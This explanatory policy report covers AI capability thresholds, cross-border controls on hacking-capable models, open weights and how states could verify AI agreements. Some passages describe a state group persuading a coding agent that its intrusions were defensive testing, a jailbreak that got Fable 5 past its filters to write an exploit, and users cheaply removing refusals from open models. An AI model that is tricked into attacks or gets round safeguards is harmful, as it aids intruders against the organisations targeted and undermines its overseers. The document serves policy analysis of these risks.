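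Outside experts could defend either answer. Mowshowitz gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by mid-July. They also used different comparison periods. METR measured the speed-up against March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with its fastest extended progress before AI contributed significantly. Two governments that agreed on "doubling" as the threshold could therefore still disagree about whether a company had reached it.

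### What a shared rule would have required

In practice, the declaration created no duties for governments. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, including ambitious security research and central logs of all critical AI development. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry protect its models even against top-tier states, but says it can't commit to that alone. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

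If the United States and its allies had adopted Anthropic's wording as a joint threshold, the American institute would have received the declaration and the forecasts behind it on 10 November, and told its partners. Specialists from several governments would then have had, say, two weeks to examine the forecasts. They would also have asked OpenAI, Google and other leading developers for the same measurement, calculated against the same baseline, because otherwise the rule would burden only the company that admitted to acceleration.

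While they investigated, governments could reasonably have required every developer near the capability threshold to keep complete logs, give an outside evaluator access, pass a security inspection and give notice of its next large training run. Anthropic already planned some of this, so the requirements would mainly have extended those measures to its competitors and let officials check them. An order to slow the research would need stronger evidence, including much that the public has not seen.

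Harsher consequences would also make companies less candid. Anthropic's admission had few consequences under its own policy. If the same admission had stopped its training runs, its forecasters would have had a strong reason to predict a speed-up just below the threshold, such as 1.9. A statement in a prospectus also isn't purely an admission against interest, because companies disclose risks there partly to avoid lawsuits, and some investors may welcome faster research. A rule based on expectations therefore needs forecasters who don't work for the company.

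A lower first trigger would also help. If governments had set it at 1.5 times the baseline, the private estimate in Anthropic's August report, just under twice the baseline, would have exceeded it. Officials would have started asking questions in August instead of November, without having to decide whether the pace had doubled.

### Early triggers and late ones

The best argument for acting early is that governments can't undo some mistakes. *The Closing Window* explains that a developer that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Governments may not recognise the point of no return when they pass it, so the paper recommends caution. Delay is particularly risky when AI systems are improving themselves. If that doubles the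 pace of development, a four-month investigation allows eight months' worth of normal progress.

Early triggers also produce false alarms, which can make a hospital wait longer for a security tool or cause a small developer to run out of money during a review. CSIS raises the possibility that models around 10²⁶ FLOP could go for months without a serious incident, in which case governments might want to raise the threshold. If governments keep stopping models that turn out to be harmless, they will find it harder to get cooperation when a dangerous one appears.

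Governments should require stronger evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. A forecast or a compute estimate is enough to justify notice, testing and better security. Long restrictions on use should be based on repeated tests, preferably by two institutes, and should expire unless governments renew them. Publishing a frontier model's weights deserves the most caution. Even doubtful evidence can justify a temporary delay, because publication can't be undone.

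## How could access to dangerous capabilities be controlled across borders?

Governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability across borders, but they can rarely stop it. Their tools work best while one company holds the only copy of a model's weights and can choose who uses the model, and they fail almost completely once someone publishes the weights. In June 2026, a United States order shut off a closed model worldwide within a day, but it also cut off defenders in allied countries.

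### Five things to control

| What to control | Tool | Who applies it | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Protection against theft, export licences, limits on publication | The developer and its government | After theft or publication, anyone can copy the files |
| Use over the internet | Customer checks, closed accounts, orders to cut users off | The developer or cloud company, sometimes on a government's order | Attackers use false names or another country's model |
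| Versions without safeguards | Staged access: the full version for vetted users, a filtered one for others | The developer, sometimes with government approval | Users trick the filters, or a vetted user misuses the model |
| Chips | Licences to export chips or use them in certain data centres | Governments of countries that design or make chips | Smuggling, and models that need few chips to run |
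| Technical knowledge | Licences to share designs and methods, even with foreign staff | Governments, through employers | Researchers publish their work and change jobs |

An attacker can get around one control without having to defeat the others. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's commercial coding agent against about thirty organisations without having the model's weights. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the group persuaded the model that the work was defensive testing, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A rival developer can also copy some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

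Knowledge is the hardest of the five to contain. American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". But when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s by classing it as a munition, the methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

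### The Claude Mythos case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it generally. The company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted programme it set up instead. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, could use the model for defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use it this way. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in usage credits.

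About 50 partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model found flaws so quickly that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months.

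In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to offer Mythos-level hacking ability to everyone. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, but designed it to withhold that ability. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

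Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. If a classifier detected a potentially harmful hacking task, it stopped Fable 5 from answering and the request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that some biology questions also went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This meant that a user who got past them would most likely get only harmless help, but also that ordinary programmers would have some requests refused.

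On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

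Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. This is Anthropic's evidence in its own defence, but if it is right, the order took a model away from the public while attackers could still get the same capabilities from other models.

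The government and the company had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, which would have given officials a reason to ask for a fix before ordering a shutdown.

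On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. In October, the company replaced Glasswing's invitations with three levels of access that security teams could apply for.

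### Which foreign defenders had access?

Anthropic has not published a full list of the foreign organisations in the programme. The UK's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported a plan to include British financial institutions that month. For the June expansion, ComplexDiscovery lists organisations in 14 countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* attributes a similar list to the Financial Times. Neither list shows that the governments of these countries could use the model.

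The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer for access than AISI. Anthropic agreed to it in principle in June, but the two sides still had to settle the terms. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, these included how much the American company could see of EU systems when European bodies used the model. The European Commission said on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to any access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)), contrary to some reports that the June order had cut ENISA off.

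By September, five months after Anthropic's first announcement, ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The agency got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then the EU's AI Act had given the Commission enforceable powers over such models, though it is unclear whether those powers had any effect on Anthropic. ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1, and so did AISI, according to an insider quoted by Techzine, so an institute with access to one version of a model may not have access to the latest one.

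The June shutdown also left an odd gap, because the government's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among the early users who kept the Preview. Some vetted companies therefore still had a model with formidable hacking skills after the public lost a newer one with filters.

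### What has the United States restricted?

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed the entry for model weights in November 2026, and as of December the American control list had no entry specific to frontier model weights.

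The June 2026 order used a different power, which lets the Commerce Department send one company an "is-informed" letter telling it privately that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter cited powers over emerging technology and over exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country, which had no precedent.

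It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see the model's answers but not its weights. The government's best reply is that distillation can turn enough answers into a copy of the model's ability. But American rules already let companies give foreign nationals in the United States a compiled program, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order, but the government has since lifted it, so the courts may never settle the question.

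Officials also obtained a restriction without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step and shared the partners' names with officials. Such an arrangement is quick and flexible, but a foreign hospital left off the list has no published rule it can use to challenge its exclusion.

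A rule that took effect on 19 November extended the chip controls to data centres. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries without importing them. Sellers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says these countries were included because chips sent there might be diverted to China. Singapore is on the list even though it belongs to the Network, so membership doesn't guarantee that a country will be treated as a trusted partner.

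The data-centre rule could seriously slow a company that wants to train a frontier model, but it would do little to hinder an attacker who wants to run one. The rule starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would take eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But just 13 H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights.

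### What does China's draft cover?

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use the model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

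The American order in June restricted use over the internet, which the Chinese draft would leave open. The draft would instead keep the technology in China while letting Chinese companies continue to sell access abroad, so it would protect an industrial lead better than it would protect foreign networks from hackers. A criminal abroad could still open an account, and only the company's own safeguards would be left to prevent misuse.

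For open-weight models, the effect of the simpler licences would depend on how officials used them. If they approved nearly everything, Chinese developers could keep publishing models as capable as Heron, the imaginary hacking model. If they refused licences for dangerous models, China could use the system to enforce an international limit on publication. But officials could also withhold harmless models to put pressure on countries that depend on them.

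### The allies' dilemma

When a government restricts a hacking model, it takes the model away from hospitals that would use it to repair their software as well as from attackers who would use it to break in. The June order applied equally to a Canadian power company and a Russian spy agency. Attackers could still use open-weight models or accounts under false names, which a law-abiding power company might be unable or unwilling to use.

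The sudden withdrawal also changed what allies were willing to rely on. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity* compares this risk with relying on another country's satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo. AI would be harder to duplicate than satellite navigation because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier models, and a single large training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

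An ally can more realistically run an open-weight or licensed model on its own servers, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a model should be good enough to sort security alerts, review code and decide which repairs to make first. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as old software and default passwords, so losing access to a frontier model for three weeks probably does an ally little harm. Losing access for a year could be much worse, because attackers would have time to gain a capability that the ally's defenders had never used.

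Government A also has good reasons to hesitate. Each new user adds an account that someone could steal, and an allied cyber agency may share staff or findings with colleagues who hack foreign networks. A could reduce these risks by limiting users to systems they own or have permission to test, and by having the company keep records. The European negotiations over Mythos suggest that B might object that those records reveal its weaknesses to a foreign company. B could ask to keep the most sensitive records on its own territory, where A's inspectors could examine them only if they had evidence of misuse.

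The two governments should agree on all this before a dangerous model exists. A could promise B a fixed number of places, publish its reasons for withdrawing access and give, say, 14 days' notice except in an emergency. B could not fully trust any of these promises, but A would have more to lose by breaking a published one than by sending another secret letter.

### An access schedule for Heron

Suppose Heron has crossed the hacking threshold proposed earlier, and its developer agrees on the following schedule with the governments of A and B. The weights stay private throughout.

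| Time | Full hacking ability | General public | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Government AI institutes and cyber agencies in A and B; about 50 makers of widely used software | No access | Named users, complete logs, no publication of flaws before repair |
| One month | Several hundred operators of hospitals, power grids, banks and similar services, including those in allied countries; incident responders | A filtered version, if two institutes fail to find a serious way around its safeguards | Use only on systems the user owns or has permission to test |
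| Six months | Any security professional who passes identity and employer checks | The filtered version, with fewer harmless requests blocked if tests support it | Governments end, change or renew the restrictions |

The software makers get access first because one repair can protect millions of users, including people in countries that never get access. But a published repair can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so hospitals and power companies need to install repairs quickly. They also need access to Heron themselves to check equipment and software that no outside maker maintains.

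A delay that looks like ordinary caution can use up all the time gained by keeping a model closed. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months, which is within the recent range, and a hospital group needs three months to find and fix its main weaknesses. If the group gets Heron after one month, it finishes in month four, a month before the open model appears. If it waits five months, as ENISA did for Mythos, it finishes in month eight and spends three months exposed to anyone with the open model.

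The schedule would also have to change with events. If the open model arrived in month three, defenders should get the full version at once, because the restriction would then mainly hold back people who obey it. If testers found a jailbreak that enabled a wide range of attacks, the company should withdraw the filtered version until it fixed the problem, but let vetted defenders keep their access. In June, the American government did roughly the opposite with foreign defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5 because of a weakness in Fable 5's filters.

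Checks on companies are the weakest part of the plan, because a criminal group could set up a plausible security firm and apply in month six. The developer should check who owns an applicant, watch for use that doesn't match the applicant's stated work, and share the names of rejected applicants with other developers. Microsoft recommends that governments agree on common minimum checks, so that a customer turned away in one country can't buy the same access in another.

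### Publishing weights

Publishing weights has "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. A court could order a website to delete them, but copies on private computers would remain.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards that a closed model has. The classifiers that protected Fable 5 ran separately on servers that Anthropic controlled, and a person running downloaded weights can leave such classifiers out. Users can also cheaply train away the model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. Licence terms are hard to enforce as well. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly adapted its models for military purposes.

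The strongest case for open weights also depends on nobody being able to recall them. A hospital in Kenya could keep a copy on its own servers, adapt it to local software and use it without sending patient data abroad, whatever the US or Chinese government decided. On 24 July 2026, six weeks after businesses lost access to Fable 5 in the middle of their work, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and others published a joint statement defending open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect.

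This is a good argument for publishing models that add little to what attackers can already download. In July, the British and American institutes found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models. It could help a defender without access to those closed models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal could use it just as freely.

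The argument is much weaker for the first model with a new ability. If Heron's developer published the weights on release day, attackers would get them at the same time as hospitals, and attackers need only one unfixed flaw. Özcan and colleagues propose making a model more open as the evidence of its safety improves. For Heron, this would mean publishing the weights only after institutes had found that doing so would give attackers little they didn't already have. A delay of several months would give defenders a head start and still preserve most of the benefits of publication.

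Companies on both sides of this argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the statement as first published, and both were in Washington that week arguing the opposite about Chinese open-weight models.

### Should some capabilities be off limits?

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, goes further than calling for vetted access. It proposes legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, and calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about which ones should be off limits. The proposal would start with AI systems that themselves improve AI. People could still use AI in research they direct, but the limits would tighten as the systems became more autonomous and capable. Microsoft is most worried about AI building successive generations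 of better AI without meaningful human oversight.

Microsoft also wants legislatures to give governments emergency powers in advance. Officials would begin by requiring information, tests, safeguards and monitoring. If those were not enough, they could restrict a developer's access to computing power or put a capability under stronger public control. This is more sensible than a fixed legal list of banned abilities, which might be out of date within months, but legislators would need to specify what evidence justifies each step. Otherwise, the next emergency could again be handled through a secret letter with no published criteria, as in June 2026.

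Microsoft has a commercial interest in how governments draw these limits because it sells computing power, security products and access to other companies' models, including Mythos Preview through its Foundry service. Customer checks would cost Microsoft money, but a small cloud company would find them harder to afford. Mandatory testing of only the most advanced models might also burden the leading developers more than a company that resells their products. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but governments should ask smaller providers and independent experts what the rules would cost before adopting Microsoft's version.

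A ban would suit some capabilities better than others. Very few people legitimately need a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, so a government could forbid companies to offer that help to the public and license a few laboratories to study the capability. A ban on hacking ability would also stop people from using models to find and fix software flaws, and developers might struggle to remove that ability without making the model worse at ordinary programming. For hacking, governments would do better to prohibit particular acts, such as giving unvetted customers an unfiltered version of the model or publishing its weights too early.

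A ban on autonomous AI research would also have to restrict how models are used, because the same model can suggest an experiment to a scientist or run thousands by itself. The law could require a named person to approve each large training run, and forbid developers to let an AI system change its own safeguards or start training a successor without that person's approval. A developer could break these rules without releasing anything, so other governments would need a way to check what happens inside its data centres.

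## How could one government check that another is keeping its word?

Inspectors could use today's methods to count the AI chips in another country's declared data centres fairly reliably. They would have much more trouble establishing what those chips had computed, and nobody has a dependable way to find a small hidden site. Running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a limit on large training runs is easier to verify than a limit on who uses a dangerous model.

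### Four claims to check

Suppose two rival countries agree to list their AI chips, announce large training runs, release only models that an institute has tested, and keep full hacking ability for vetted defenders. Each will want to check four claims about the other:

1. It has listed all its AI chips and said where they are.
2. It has announced every training run above the agreed size.
3. The models its companies are running are the ones the institute tested.
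4. Only approved users can reach the unfiltered versions.

Most of the difficulty in verification comes from promises that cover all of something, such as every data centre in a country. A country can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but it can't prove in the same way that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. Iraq faced this problem after it secretly destroyed undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991. It kept poor records of the destruction and spent the next decade failing to convince UN inspectors that the weapons were gone.

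The parties also need to define their terms, which *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) lists among the main lessons of nuclear verification. If one country counts later fine-tuning as part of a training run and the other doesn't, each may accuse the other of cheating even though both followed the rules as they understood them.

### How the checks work

| Method | What it can show | How far anyone has tried it |
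|---|---|---|
| Declared inventories | Who owns the listed chips and where they are | Routine for nuclear material; for AI chips, mainly estimates by outsiders |
| Inspections | Whether the listed chips are present and set up as declared | Routine at nuclear sites; no publicly known visits between rivals for AI |
| Records from chips and data centres | What the chips computed and which model they ran | Limited commercial use, and pilots on a few racks of servers |
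| Observation of power use and construction | Large undeclared sites | Researchers already map big data centres this way |
| Interviews with staff | Secret projects, and the reasons for odd records | Routine in banks and nuclear plants; poor results with hostile governments |

A government's inventory of its AI chips is more believable if others can check it against the number the factories shipped. AI chips are unusually suitable for this because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the factories shipped a million chips to a country's buyers and its government listed 900,000, the other side would know to ask about the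 rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that firms document every transfer and storage of components, and that factories be monitored through inspections, cameras and staff interviews. There is a precedent for monitoring factories this way. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet (later Russian) missile plant at Votkinsk and watched what left it, while Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same in Utah.

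Inspectors need to know what chips are used for as well as how many there are. A developer could save copies of a model's weights at intervals during a declared training run. Inspectors would then choose a few intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy to the next on computers they trust, and see whether the results matched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines such reruns with power meters and other sensors, which give a separate estimate of the site's total computing. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If the sensors show that the chips were busy all month but the declared jobs account for only 6 × 10²⁴, the operator would have to explain the other 4 × 10²⁴ or so.

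Chips can also keep records of their own work. These records are easy to collect, but inspectors have to trust whoever designed the chip, and a Chinese inspector may not want to rely on records from an American one. External devices avoid this problem because both countries can examine them or build them together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, some on the chip and some off it. The layers are largely independent, so a government that defeated one would still have to get past the others.

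To check that a company is running the tested model, an institute can record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Inspectors can also capture a sample of requests and answers, run the same requests through the tested copy and compare the answers. Small numerical differences between machines can change the answers, so the comparison has to be statistical. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the firm is building a pilot of this kind on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo makes the hardware, so it has an interest in the field's success. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a tougher trial, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

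Access limits are harder to check because doing so requires information about customers. Inspectors could compare a sample of accounts with the approved list, or pose as an unapproved company and try to buy the unfiltered version. Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that well-designed systems can also keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. None of these methods would detect a stolen copy of the weights running elsewhere.

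Staff may know about activity that meters don't record. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Tracking them will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Interviews also depend on people feeling free to talk. In early 2003, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors unless an official or a tape recorder was in the room.

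AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods would be enough, and compares hiding a forbidden training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the control tower noticing. That seems roughly right for a declared data centre, but it doesn't help with one that inspectors haven't been told about.

### A random check of 300 chips

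Inspectors can't examine every chip at a large site, but they don't need to. Suppose a data centre has listed 100,000 chips, and 1 percent of them (1,000 chips) are missing or doing forbidden work. If inspectors pick 300 at random, the chance that at least one is among the 1,000 is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent.

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends mainly on the share of chips at fault, and hardly at all on the size of the site. As a rule of thumb, the sample should be about three divided by that share. This result is encouraging, but it would be a mistake to rely on it.

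| Situation at a site with 100,000 listed chips | Chance that a check of 300 finds something |
|---|---|
| 1,000 chips at fault, and inspectors recognise every one they check | 95% |
| 1,000 at fault, but inspectors recognise only half of those they check | 78% |
| 100 at fault | 26% |
| 13 at fault, enough to hold a model of one terabyte | 4% |
| Any number at fault, all of them missing from the list | 0% |

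Inspectors can easily recognise a missing chip by its empty slot, but a misused chip looks like any other, so detecting misuse depends on the records described above. The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose the sample themselves from all the chips, and that the operator doesn't know which ones they will pick.

Timing can matter more than sample size. Suppose the operator uses the whole site for a forbidden training run, but only for 30 days in the year. One surprise visit on a random day has an 8 percent chance of falling within that period. Twelve such visits raise the chance to 64 percent, and visits announced in advance would be less likely to catch the run. Continuous monitoring would help close this gap, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require it at declared sites. Where the checks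 can't give enough assurance, the draft would require operators to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is reliable, but it also prevents the chips from doing permitted work.

The same check can also cast suspicion on honest countries. If 1 percent of the chips at an honest site are away for repair, a check of 300 will find at least one empty slot 95 percent of the time. Inspectors who find a chip missing should therefore ask why and look at the repair records, and the parties should agree beforehand what counts as an acceptable answer.

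### Sites that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. They also concluded that the proposals give it less attention than monitoring known sites. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, while only four include human intelligence and interviews.

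How hard a site is to find depends mostly on its size. The figures below follow their analysis, and the added training times assume chips run at 40 percent of top speed.

| H100 chips | Power | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Copies of a one-terabyte model it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building | About 10 months | About 770 |
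| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years | About 77 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 80 years | 7 |

Satellite images work well for finding the largest data centres in this table. An automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of images and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on that one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Electricity records are less conclusive, even where a power company will share them, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. A 0.1-megawatt data centre would look like any of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

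Those results assume that nobody is deliberately concealing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. Production figures provide a rough check on how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Small companies are probably using most of those for ordinary work, but 100,000 of them in one place could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

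No combination of known methods can prove that a country isn't secretly training a large model. Panda warns against letting this kind of worst-case thinking dominate the design of an agreement. An agreement can still be worth having if a violation big enough to matter would probably be discovered in time for the other side to respond. That seems achievable for training at present, since anyone running a hidden site also has to obtain chips, hire engineers and keep them quiet. It doesn't seem achievable for the use of an existing model, because a few dozen chips could run several copies of Heron and nobody should expect to find so few.

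*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with an earlier dispute about how much checking is enough. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, the Soviets would accept no more than three, and they never agreed on a number. That summer, they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and carried on testing underground. Governments could limit an AI agreement in the same way, starting with data centres that satellites can see. They would reach an agreement sooner, but it would leave out the smaller sites.

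### Confirming a fact without revealing the model

Inspectors with enough access to check a model may also be able to steal it. Even without access to the weights, they could learn how a developer arranges its chips, who its customers are, or what an army uses the site for. The Oxford report calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it makes governments reluctant to admit inspectors who could clear them of suspicion.

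Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Under the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range weapons, the host could cover the warheads on a missile, and inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing what was underneath. Amodo describes a similar principle for AI, in which the two sides agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders may check, and the developer withholds everything else, including weights, training data and customer data.

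One government could check which AI programs another has run by using confidential computing, which is built into hardware. The chip runs a job inside a sealed area that even the owner of the data centre can't read. It then issues a signed statement that a particular program ran on a particular model, identified by its fingerprint. An inspector can check the signature and the fingerprint without opening the files. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, this already works at limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive, and some recent Nvidia chips support it. The most sensitive computations would need serious investment in data-centre security, and building a system that works at scale might take a few years of intense effort.

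Another option is cryptographic proof. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and give a rival a result the rival can verify without seeing the data. A developer could in principle prove that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or that the model now serving customers is the one that passed the institute's tests. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the original work, so nobody can yet produce one for a whole frontier training run. The idea has support in China as well as the West. Dong, who writes for a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favours cryptographic proof that reveals neither weights nor data.

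Both techniques can verify only the specific claim being tested, so even a perfect proof that one cluster ran the approved model contains no information about a second cluster. They can make inspections of declared sites less intrusive, and perhaps make a government willing to declare more sites, but they can't replace the search for hidden ones.

Some military data centres will probably stay closed to inspectors, whatever verification technology is available. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. *The Closing Window* suggests examining satellite images, power supplies and records of chip sales instead of going inside. That could give a rival a fair idea of how much computing power a closed site has, but not of how it is used.

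### What could the United States and China test together?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, draws on lessons from past cooperation and examines how broad aims can become concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Judging by the names, the first includes inspectors and audits, the second cryptographic evidence, and the third monitored chips and data centres. The twelve co-authors, who include Chinese and Western researchers, regard the approaches as complementary and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity. They want the United States and China to develop the tools in a way that both can trust, and say that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with officials and industry.

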